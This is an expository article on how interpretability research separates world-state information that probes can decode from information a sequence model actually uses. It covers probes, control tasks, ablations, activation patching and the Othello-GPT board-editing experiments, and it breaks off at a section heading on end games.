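# Decodable versus causally used world representations in sequence models

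## What it means to decode a world state and what it means to use it

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in a series of symbols, called tokens, and predicts the next one. In large language models, the best-known kind, the tokens are words and pieces of words, but the same design also works with moves in a board game or instructions for a robot. Most sequences reflect a situation that the tokens describe only indirectly. For example, a list of Othello moves determines the colour of every disc on the board, although no token stands for a colour. The world state is the set of facts about such a situation at a given moment.

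In many sequence models, a small classifier can recover the world state from the model's internal activations, even when the model was trained only to predict the next token. A state that can be recovered this way is decodable. A representation of the state is causally used if changing it, and nothing else, changes the model's predictions as a change in the world state would. A representation can be perfectly decodable and have no effect on any prediction, so decoding it does not show that the model uses it.

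### From tokens to output scores

Most models in this line of research are transformers. Othello-GPT is a convenient small example, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The model first looks up a vector, here a list of 512 numbers, for every token in the sequence. Eight layers then process these vectors in turn. Within each layer, attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and a small feed-forward network then works on each position separately. A causal mask prevents attention from using later positions, so the vector at move 20 can depend only on moves 1 to 20. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation.

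Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives. The running sum is called the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper, on which several layers may build up a record of the world while other layers already use it. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the vector at the last position into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, an objective that does not mention the board.

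### Probes and what their accuracy is worth

To find out whether activations carry some variable, researchers freeze the model, run it on many inputs and train a small classifier, a probe, to predict the variable from the activations. The simplest kind is linear. For one square of an Othello board, which can be empty, black or white, the linear probe computes

softmax(*Wx*),

where *x* is the activation and *W* is a table of weights with one row for each of the three contents. Each row yields a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, and softmax turns the three sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer in between, softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and it can pick up combinations that no weighted sum can.

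Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that the model and the probe are trained separately and are linked only through the model's activations. The probe's training does not depend on how the model later uses those activations. High probe accuracy is therefore evidence only about what one layer contains, and even that evidence must be interpreted with care.

Some of a probe's accuracy does not depend on the model's training. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained linear probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights, the probes misread 26.7 to 28.9 per cent of squares, depending on the layer. Always answering "empty" would have been wrong 47 per cent of the time. The probes could beat this baseline because a random network preserves much of the information about the moves in its input. Linear probes on the model trained on random legal games still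 misread 20.4 to 23.1 per cent of squares. As measured by linear probes, training therefore accounted for only a few percentage points of the improvement over the baseline.

A probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this, using ELMo, a language model from before transformers took over, and the task of labelling words with one of 45 parts of speech. For their control task they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed in every sentence. Grammar is of no help with such labels. The probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

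| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its score of 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo.

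Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that such a control hardly resembles language. It always gives a word like "love" the same label, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so the ideal way to solve the task is to memorise each word's label. They proposed comparing the information in a representation before and after applying a fixed function to it. According to Belinkov, later work found the two criteria almost equivalent in theory and in practice, and control tasks have stayed in use. A control should offer the probe the same shortcut as the real data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for instance, uses probes to predict which internal states from a written chain of reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the chain work more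 often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest still beat that control.

*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) applies a more exact version of the idea to world states. It studies a transformer trained on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text gave the grid before and after each program but never the states in between. The method trains one probe to predict the intermediate states that the instructions actually produce, and another to predict the states that would follow if the instructions had different meanings. Both scores partly reflect the probe's own ability to learn. If the altered meanings are no harder to learn, any higher score for the true states must come from what the language model learned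 in training.

Passing all these controls still does not show that the model needs the variable. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet probes recovered the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8 per cent accuracy, against 82.9 per cent for the same network trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Chance was 50 per cent. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word vectors. With word vectors learned from scratch, it fell to about 63 per cent for both networks.

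In a synthetic test, the same researchers made the answer depend only on the first letters of two strings and inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks. These were bag-of-words and recurrent models, so the exact accuracies do not carry over to transformers, but the reasoning does. Training rewards good predictions, which puts little pressure on a network with spare capacity to discard a useless variable. A variable that correlates with an important one will also be decodable to the extent of that correlation, whether or not the model uses it.

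### A model with two numbers

A small model illustrates the difference between decoding and use. Its activation consists of two numbers, (*s*, *p*), and its output score is 3*s*. On one input the activation is (4, 2), so the score is 12. A linear probe with weights (0, 1) reads *p* without error on every input. Changing *p* from 2 to 7 changes the probe's output to 7 but leaves the score at 12. Changing *s* from 4 to 5 instead raises the score to 15. Here *p* is an inert representation, meaning that it can be decoded but does not affect the output.

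Suppose the example is changed so that *p* always equals *s* on real inputs, because both are copies of one fact about the world. The weights (0, 1), (1, 0) and (½, ½) now all give a perfect probe for that fact, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. An experimenter who gets (0, 1) and changes the activation along that direction alone will see no effect and may wrongly conclude that the model ignores the fact, when it actually uses the other copy. A failed intervention on one direction is therefore evidence that the model does not use that direction, but only indirect evidence that it does not use the variable.

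Both mismatches occur in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the positions covering the objects influenced the answer, although probes could decode the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, probes decoded the count from those positions accurately, but altering them did not affect the answer, perhaps because attention no longer carried information from them to the position that gives the answer. Inspecting a probe's weights also does not settle whether the model uses the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that, for a probe separating true from false statements, the model's features closest to the probe's direction need not be those that drive the model's behaviour.

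### Edits, ablations and swaps

Testing whether a model uses a world state means intervening on its activations while it runs. Three kinds of intervention are common in the literature, and they support different conclusions.

An edit changes an activation to try to make the model predict as if a variable had a different value. The experimenter may push the activation along a probe's direction, or adjust it step by step until the probe's output matches the new value. The first edits to Othello-GPT changed a single disc in this way. If there is a ground-truth simulator, a program that computes the correct consequences of the new state, the experimenter can compare the model's new predictions with the correct ones. The comparison needs a null baseline, which is the score with no edit or with a random edit of the same size, because the old predictions often remain partly right after a small change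 in the world. A successful edit is evidence of sufficiency, meaning that changing this much of the activation is enough to produce the predictions that fit the new state. A failed edit is harder to interpret, as the two copies above show.

An ablation removes something, whether by overwriting it with zeros, by substituting its average over many inputs, or by deleting a direction from the activation. If performance collapses, the deleted part was apparently necessary. But deleting almost anything does some harm, so the amount of harm has to exceed that of a comparable random deletion. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this standard to BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. They kept deleting directions from its last layer until no linear probe could recover a given property, and compared BERT's accuracy at predicting words with its accuracy after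 deleting as many random directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words predicted, intact | After deleting the property | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Part of speech clearly passes the test, but the start of a phrase does not. A probe detects phrase starts with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer, yet deleting this information does not hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers, so this result applies only to the last layer. They also count dependency labels among the properties that BERT uses. The drop to 7.1 is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because removing the labels meant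 deleting 738 directions, and deleting that many random directions had nearly the same effect. Across the six properties they examined, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with importance as measured by ablation.

An ablation that does not hurt performance is also limited evidence that the model does not use the ablated representation. The model may encode the same variable elsewhere (redundant encoding), or later parts of the network may compensate for the damage (self-repair).

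In a swap, also called an interchange intervention or, more commonly, activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on one input, saves some of its activations, and writes them over the matching activations during a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the technique with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run at some layer raises the score of "Paris" and lowers that of "Rome", then that layer carries the identity of the landmark in a form that later layers use. An ablation at the same place would also disturb whatever else the activations contain, such as the language of the sentence, which the swap preserves because both prompts share it. A swap also inserts values that the model itself has computed, so it tends to produce fewer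 activations unlike those from real inputs.

Swapping activations can test sufficiency or necessity, depending on the direction of the swap. Suppose a model shows the behaviour of interest on a clean prompt but not on a corrupted one. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation suffices to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, using the example of two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both, restoring A alone has no effect, but breaking A alone ruins the output. If the third needs only one of them, restoring A repairs the output, but breaking A has no visible effect because B still works. A world state that a model stores twice behaves in the second way, so experimenters who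 only break components will miss it. Self-repair is usually incomplete, though. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components made up about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the rest was still visible.

Restoring an activation late in the network can be sufficient to bring back a behaviour without showing where the decisive step took place, because that activation already contains the results of everything before it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls for swaps that restore the behaviour, ablations that destroy it, and the same effect on examples not used to find the mechanism.

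### Used, partly used and unused

A decodable world state may be used, partly used or unused. It is used if interventions on it reliably shift the predictions as the corresponding change in the world would. It is partly used if the predictions move in the right direction but fall well short, or move correctly for only some consequences of the change. It is unused if adequate interventions leave the behaviour unchanged. Partial use is common and unsurprising. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think many networks may combine a model of the world with rules of thumb, and they name Othello-GPT as an example.

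A finding that a model uses or doesn't use a variable holds only for a particular task and set of inputs. If the two-number model had a second output equal to 2*p*, it would use *p* for that output but not for the first. Elazar and colleagues found a milder case in BERT. When the word to be predicted was visible in the input, deleting information about where phrases start improved accuracy by 0.2 points. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, the same deletion lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for deleting random directions. The difference is small, but it would be wrong to say without qualification that BERT uses phrase boundaries or that it doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about swaps, which give evidence only about the prompts used in them.

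Li, Viégas and Wattenberg have turned these distinctions into formal criteria. They begin with a world *W*, an observation process α that turns the world into input data *X*, and a network *f* that maps *X* to outputs *Y*. Cutting the network at some layer splits *f* into *f*₁, which produces the activations *Z*, and *f*₂, which turns *Z* into outputs. The activations contain a world model *M* if a simple function *g*, such as a linear probe, recovers from *Z* a simplified description of the world:

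*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ₁(*w*) for every state *w* of the world,

where φ₁ is the simplification, for example "the contents of the 64 squares". Both *g* and φ₁ have to come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance. Without that restriction any activation would contain a model of anything it had the information to reconstruct.

Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. The world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could recover it from the input. Counts of which words occur near one another already contain a rough linear model of geography and social relations, so finding such a model inside a network does not show that the network constructed it. The world model is *emergent* only if no simple function could recover it from the output either. This excludes a representation of sentiment in a network trained to report the sentiment of a text, since such a network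 can hardly avoid representing sentiment.

None of this yet connects *M* with what the network does. The authors' own illustration is a layer with two parts, one of which contains the world model while *f*₂ looks only at the other, which is the two-number example in general form. They therefore add a requirement about the second half of the network. A world model is *causally complete* if some function φ₂ computes the output from *M* alone:

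φ₂(*g*(*z*)) = *f*₂(*z*).

The computation then factors through the representation, meaning that the network could do everything it does after the cut if it received only *M*. In the two-number model, *s* meets this condition with φ₂(*s*) = 3*s*, and *p* in general does not. Large language models will rarely meet it for any world model a person could describe, so the paper also defines a weaker condition, a *causal* world model, in which *M* need only determine some aspect of the output that varies from input to input. Its example is a single neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017 in a network trained on product reviews. The neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment, and fixing it at different values made the generated text positive or negative, although it did not determine which letter came next. A world model may also be *local*, meaning that the equations hold only for some states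 of the world. The paper suggests that local models may be the most anyone will find for general-purpose systems.

The equations are idealised, so in practice a good approximation has to suffice. In the earlier case where *p* and *s* are equal on every real input, 3*p* always equals the output. The output therefore factors through *p* as well as through *s*, and no amount of ordinary data can show that the network ignores *p*. The difference appears only when someone sets *p* and *s* to different values. For this reason, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg advise checking the causal equation on activations that no input produces. This check can separate use from correlation, but the network may respond to the oddity of the activation rather than to the variable the experimenter meant to change.

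## Othello-GPT: changing one disc and checking the predicted moves against the rules

An edit to a model's activations is easiest to judge when a short program can compute what the model should predict afterwards. This is possible in Othello because the rules determine the legal moves on any arrangement of discs, including arrangements that no game could produce.

### The game and the model

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

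Suppose Black opens on C5, which captures the white disc on D5, and White replies on C6, which captures the same disc back. The occupied part of the board is now:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | white | | |
| **5** | black | white | black |
| **4** | | black | white |

Black has four legal moves: C7, D6, E3 and F4. D6, for example, traps the white disc on D5 against the black disc on D4.

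Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a model with eight layers and about 25 million weights, on 20 million games of random legal moves. On games that it had not seen in training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves.

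The top prediction tests only one move per board, but Othello-GPT learned more than that. In random games every legal move is equally likely, so the best prediction spreads the probability evenly over the legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as having learned this uniform distribution. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained a new model of the same size and measured how close it came to the best prediction. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.029, compared with 2.011 for a perfect predictor and 4.094 for one that ignored the earlier moves. A model this accurate must somehow take account of the discs on the board, but it could do so without using the particular record that a probe reads.

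### Changing a disc in the activation

To edit the network's representation of the board, Li and colleagues first needed a probe that could read it accurately. Their linear probes misread at least a fifth of the squares. Probes with one hidden layer misread far fewer, only 1.7 per cent after the seventh layer, compared with 26.2 per cent at the same layer of an untrained network.

An edit changes the recorded colour of one disc and leaves the list of moves in the input alone. In the example above, it might turn the black disc on D4 white. If *B* is the real board and *B*′ the edited one, the procedure runs as follows:

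1. Run the model on the moves played so far, up to a chosen starting layer.
2. Take the activation *x* at the last position and feed it to that layer's probe. Compute the cross-entropy loss *L*, which is large as long as the probe gives a low probability to the new contents of the square.
3. Change the activation by gradient descent, *x* ← *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*, where α is the step size, and repeat until the probe's output matches *B*′. Gradient descent normally adjusts a network's weights. Here the weights of both the model and the probe stay fixed, and only the 512 numbers in *x* change.
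4. Pass the new activation through the next layer, then edit the result with the next layer's probe. Continue in this way to the last layer.
5. Record the model's move predictions.

The probes were trained only to recognise the contents of squares, and the edit does not use the legal moves on *B*′, so it does not push the model directly towards those moves. If the predictions still change to fit *B*′, the later layers must have computed them from the edited activations.

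The repetition in step 4 is necessary because the model tends to restore the disc's original colour. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers flipped the disc on C4 in the fifth layer's activation, but the probe on the sixth layer decoded the original colour again. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the disc kept its new colour. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg attribute the restoration to the earlier positions in the sequence. The edit changes only the last position, so attention in later layers can still copy information about the real board from the earlier ones. Editing a single layer improved the predictions, but less than repeated edits did. However, Brodjian and colleagues later changed discs in their own model with a single edit, provided they made it in a middle layer.

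The edit is repeated up to the top layer, so the last edits are close enough to the output that they might change the move scores directly, without the model using the board. The results for different starting layers count against this. When Li and colleagues edited only the deepest layers, probes there decoded the new board but the predictions did not adapt to it, so the change has to enter early enough for later layers to process it. Starting too early also worked badly, because the first layers have not yet formed a reliable record of the board. Starting at layer 4, which meant editing five layers, worked best.

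An edit could also disturb other discs, since a single activation encodes all 64 squares. The researchers tried penalizing changes to the probe's output on the other 63. The error score described below was 0.22 without the penalty and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with it, depending on the penalty's weight. The scores showed no steady trend, so the penalty did not clearly help.

### Counting wrong moves

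With D4 turned white, Black's legal moves in the example are C3, C7 and E3. D6 and F4 are no longer legal because both depended on a black disc on D4. C3 is now legal because it traps the white disc on D4 against the black disc on E5.

To score an edit, Li and colleagues counted the legal moves on the edited board, which gives a number *N*, and took the model's *N* highest-ranked predictions. They then added up the false positives (illegal moves among the top *N*) and the false negatives (legal moves missing from it). In the example *N* is 3:

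| Top three predictions | False positives | False negatives | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3, C7, E3 | none | none | 0 |
| C7, D6, E3 | D6 | C3 | 2 |
| D6, E3, F4 | D6, F4 | C3, C7 | 4 |

The list has as many places as there are legal moves, *N*, so each illegal move on it leaves out a legal one and adds two errors. If *k* of the top *N* predictions are legal, the score is 2(*N* − *k*).

The null baseline is the score of the model's unedited predictions against the rules for the edited board. In the example, a model unaffected by the edit would rank C7, D6, E3 and F4 about equally, so its top three would contain one or two mistakes, for a score of 2 or 4. The study's baseline is similarly low because the edits changed the legality of only 2.12 squares on average.

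Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that produced boards they classed as reachable by legal play and 1,000 that produced unreachable boards. The average fell from 2.68 errors without an edit to 0.12 with one on the reachable boards, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Because errors come in pairs, an average of 0.12 over 1,000 boards means about 60 wrong moves, on at most about 60 boards. The edited model therefore ranked exactly the right moves at the top on at least 94 per cent of reachable boards and, by the same calculation, at least 97 per cent of unreachable ones.

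The researchers also used the edit to measure which discs a prediction depends on. They edited the squares one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the model's top move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal had large effects and nearly all the others had small ones. In a second model, trained on games between expert players, many other squares mattered too, as expected if its predictions also reflect strategy.

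These maps have gaps because of the rules. If a move captures two discs in one line, recolouring the disc farther from the new one leaves the move legal, so that disc appears not to matter. A move that captures along two lines also stays legal if one of those lines no longer captures anything. On the edited board in the example, E3 captures E4 vertically and D4 diagonally, so it would stay legal if just one of those discs were black. An unchanged prediction after an edit therefore suggests that the model doesn't use the edited disc only if a check with the simulator shows that the prediction should have changed.

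### Boards that no game can reach

The example board with D4 turned white is unreachable. After two moves, a real game always has three discs of each colour, but the edited board has two black discs and four white. No sequence of moves in the training data leads to this position, so the model cannot have memorized a response to it. Correct predictions must come from a calculation that also works for new combinations of discs. The low error on unreachable boards is therefore stronger evidence than the results on reachable boards that the model computes legal moves from its record of the board.

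The evidence does not show that the model has learned the rules in a general form. Whether a move is legal depends on a few lines of discs, and even on a board that legal play can't reach, each line may be common in real games. A collection of rules for local patterns could therefore pass the test if it used the edited record of the board as input.

The two sets may also be less distinct than their labels suggest. Brodjian and colleagues point out that the 2022 implementation flips a disc on a real board without ensuring that the result is reachable. They repeated the experiment on their own model with 1,000 flips and searched exhaustively for a game that would lead to each edited board. They found one for 441 boards, established that none existed for 555, and could not settle the remaining 4. Edits worked about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards, so the original conclusion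 that the model responds correctly even to boards it could never have met still holds.

Such edits do not always succeed. Brodjian and colleagues trained the same architecture on a variant of Othello without captures, where discs never change colour. Every game fills in the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. Probes read this board perfectly, even from an untrained network, but none of the editing methods could make the model predict the moves for a recoloured disc. Training had not required the model to represent colour separately from position.

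### What a count of wrong moves misses

The top-*N* score uses only the ranking of the moves. In the example, a model that assigned probabilities of 60, 20 and 6 per cent to the legal moves C3, C7 and E3, and 5 per cent to the illegal D6, would score zero errors, although a perfect prediction gives each legal move one third. The scoring program also supplies *N*, so the score doesn't test whether the number of legal moves can be read from the model's probabilities. To partly address this, Li and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with a uniform distribution over the legal moves, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The result followed the same trend as the error counts.

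Brodjian and colleagues scored the probabilities with two measures. The Edit Index covers only the squares whose legality changes, and runs from −1, if the predictions match the old board, to +1, if they match the new one. Edit Fidelity covers the whole output, and is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 if the edit is no better than doing nothing, and negative if it makes the output worse overall. On standard Othello, gradient edits moved the index from −0.93 to +0.83, with a fidelity of 0.72. The predictions moved most of the way to the edited board, but 28 per cent of the original error in the probabilities remained. This is a different trained model, so the figure does not apply to Othello-GPT, but it shows how inaccurate the probabilities can be even when the right moves are ranked highest.

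Both studies check only the next move. A real change to the board would affect the rest of the game, since a recoloured disc can later trap others or be trapped itself. A good score shows that the model uses the edited disc for its next prediction, but not whether the change would persist after further moves.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes can accurately decode the board from Othello-GPT when discs are labelled "mine" if they belong to the player whose turn it is and "yours" if they belong to the opponent. Linear probes for black, white and empty had reached only about 75 per cent accuracy, which had suggested that the model's record of the board was inherently nonlinear. With the new labels, linear probes on the same trained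 model reached 99.6 per cent, compared with 98.7 per cent for the best nonlinear probe for black and white.

The two sets of labels contain the same information once it is clear whose turn it is, but they are not linearly related. Let *m* be +1 for one of my discs and −1 for one of yours, and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc's colour *c*, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

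*c* = *m* × *t*.

No weighted sum of *m* and *t* gives this product. In a large sample where each player is to move half the time, a disc that is mine is black about as often as it is white, so the direction for *m* provides no information about colour by itself. A hidden layer solves the problem with just two units, because

*c* = ReLU(*m* + *t*) + ReLU(−*m* − *t*) − 1.

When *m* and *t* are equal, one of the two ReLU terms is 2 and the result is +1; when they differ, both terms are zero and the result is −1. The nonlinear probes of 2022 could therefore read the colours by converting "mine" and "yours" into black and white themselves.

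This also explains why the linear probes reached only 75 per cent accuracy. About 53 per cent of squares in the 2022 data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on 53 per cent of squares plus half of the remaining 47 per cent, or about 76.5 per cent.

Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" also suits this task better than labelling them by colour, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players and one set of weights can serve on every turn. Nanda and colleagues found signs of this in the model's attention, where some components attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) also found that linear probes read the board far better with the relative labels than with colours, and that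 probes using the relative labels worked even in a model with a single layer.

### Editing by adding a vector

With a linear representation, an edit no longer needs gradient descent. The weights of the linear probe supply a direction *p* in the activation for each possible state of each square. To turn one of your discs into mine, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" on that square to the activation at each layer:

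*x* ← *x* + α*p*,

where α sets the size of the push. Adding the direction for "empty" removes a disc from the record altogether, a change that the 2022 experiments had not tried. Using the same top-*N* score on 1,000 cases, they obtained these average errors:

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient edit | Added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

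The two methods do about equally well on flips, differing by about ten wrong moves over a thousand boards. For erased discs, the added vector does better, with about 10 wrong moves compared with about 55. The more important result is that such a simple edit works at all. Gradient descent can search for any change that satisfies the probe, including one that exploits quirks of the probe's hidden layer. An added vector has a fixed direction, and only its size can be adjusted. When that direction moves the predictions to the right set of moves, the model's later layers must respond to it in much the way the probe's label implies. As with the gradient edits, changing too few layers left the predictions largely unchanged. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this happens because information written by earlier layers persists in the residual stream, or because the network repairs itself.

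The researchers also traced where the "empty" direction comes from. Each move token names the square where a player has just placed a disc, and discs never leave the board, so the model can work out which squares are empty from the list of moves alone. Attention in the first layer copies this information to later positions. What it writes for a given move points almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction for that square (the average cosine similarity is −0.862, where −1 is exactly opposite). The probe therefore found a direction that the model itself writes, and the edit showed that later layers use it.

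Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model represents which discs changed colour on the latest move. Linear probes detected these flipped discs well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of up to 97 out of 100. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction, which should make the model predict as if the disc had kept its old colour. The average error fell from 1.686 to 0.486, a reduction of about 71 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent when they added the vectors for mine and yours. The "flipped" direction therefore affects the predictions, but editing it does not completely change the model's representation of the board. One likely reason is that the edit leaves the disc's recorded owner in place, so the activation contains conflicting information about the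 same square.

More recent work has probed for more than the contents of squares. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that linear probes on OthelloGPT's activations accurately separate legal from illegal moves. The probes also distinguish three ways of breaking the rules: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc and moving out of turn. Testing whether the model uses these distinctions to choose its predictions would take separate edits.

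### When a linear probe fails

The 2022 and 2023 edits made the same change but labeled it differently. In any given position, the player to move is fixed, so changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing it from mine to yours, or the reverse. The gradient edits could therefore work even though their probes used labels that did not match the model's own variables. A linear probe, however, needs one direction that works in every position, and there was none for black and white. Linear probes trained only on positions with Black to move would have avoided this problem, because "black" always means "mine" in those positions.

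When a linear probe fails, the model may lack the information, encode it nonlinearly, or linearly encode a related variable the researcher did not consider. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" and imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and contains a neuron equal to the square of the distance between them. A researcher who probes for distance would call the representation nonlinear, even though the network linearly represents squared distance, the quantity that appears in Newton's law. In Othello-GPT, the better variable to probe for was likewise the one that appears in the calculation the model has to perform. It therefore helps to work out which form of a world state the predictions require, and train a probe on that form, before concluding that the state is missing or nonlinear.

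## Othello-GPT, Pythia and Mamba: layers that can be read and layers where edits matter

Even a probe for the right variable can be most accurate at a layer where editing that variable no longer changes the output. When Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT, the edits worked best when they started at the fourth layer and failed when they were limited to the deepest layers. Yet their nonlinear probes misread 3.4 per cent of squares after the fourth layer, twice as many as after the seventh. An appendix names layer 5 as the best start, with 0.22 errors instead of 0.12, so the best starting point is known only to within one layer.

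These edits ran through several consecutive layers, so they cannot show which layer used the new board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call the procedure an ensemble of interventions on different layers. They consider a single layer a useful unit for reading a world model, but think that controlling the world model may require edits at several layers. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers that learn more than one variant of the game, adds steering vectors at every layer. The paper notes that this gives the strongest steering but may be more than is needed, and it leaves single-layer tests to future work.

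### Editing one layer at a time

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh and colleagues took a partial game and two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the model on the game ending in B, then changed the activation at a single layer so that the probe decoded the board A would have produced. If later layers use the board from that activation, the model's scores for the following move should become more similar to its scores after A. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between these two lists of scores before and after the edit, averaged over 50 games.

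The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. At the last two layers they had no effect on the next move, although linear probes read 99.5 per cent of squares correctly there, compared with 98.3 per cent at layer 4. Cosine similarity is a coarser measure than a count of wrong moves, because two boards that differ by one move share many legal replies, so their scores are similar even without an edit. The result still agrees with Li and colleagues' finding from editing only the deepest layers with a different kind of probe.

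Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller models. A model with one layer and one attention head still chose legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Probes read the board from one-layer models about as well as from the first layer of deeper ones, but editing the one-layer models' activations did not change the next move. A model with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-sized one. In a one-layer model, the activation after the only layer goes straight to the output weights, so no later layer can work out new legal moves from an edited board. Edits at the last layer of any model would be expected to fail for the same reason. The researchers conclude that shallow networks represent the board without using it, but the failed edits leave open whether the single layer uses some record of the board internally, between its attention and its feed-forward network.

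### Why the board stays readable after its last use

Whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Suppose the first five layers write the board as a vector *b*, and the next two read *b* and add a vector *m* that encodes the legal moves. Leaving aside the final rescaling of the activation, the output weights *U* then produce the scores

*U*(*b* + *m*) = *Ub* + *Um*.

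If *Ub* is close to zero, the scores depend almost entirely on *m*. A probe can still decode *b* from the sum, but replacing *b* with another board at this point has almost no effect on the scores, because *m* still contains the moves for the old board. Training puts little pressure on the model to remove *b*, since leaving it in barely affects the predictions.

Othello-GPT seems to divide its work in this way. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes the first five layers as building the board, the sixth and seventh as computing legal moves, and the eighth as tidying the output. The researchers found neurons whose activity follows short rules about discs, including 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. Removing such neurons did the most damage when they were in the sixth and seventh layers. Hazineh and colleagues' edits had no effect when made after the seventh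 and eighth layers, by which point the model has apparently finished computing the legal moves.

A swap can also fail because it is made at too early a layer. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tested a 28-layer language model, trained with reinforcement learning, on 100 pairs of boards with different best moves. The researchers replaced the activation at the position where the model gives its answer with the one from the other board. At layer 25, the model then gave the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without a swap. An activation from an unrelated board changed the answer in only 12 cases. The same swap at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. One possible reason is that attention had not yet moved the relevant information from earlier positions to the answer position. By layer 25, the copied activation may already contain the chosen move, so the successful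 swap does not show that the model uses a representation of the board at that layer.

### End games in Othello-GPT

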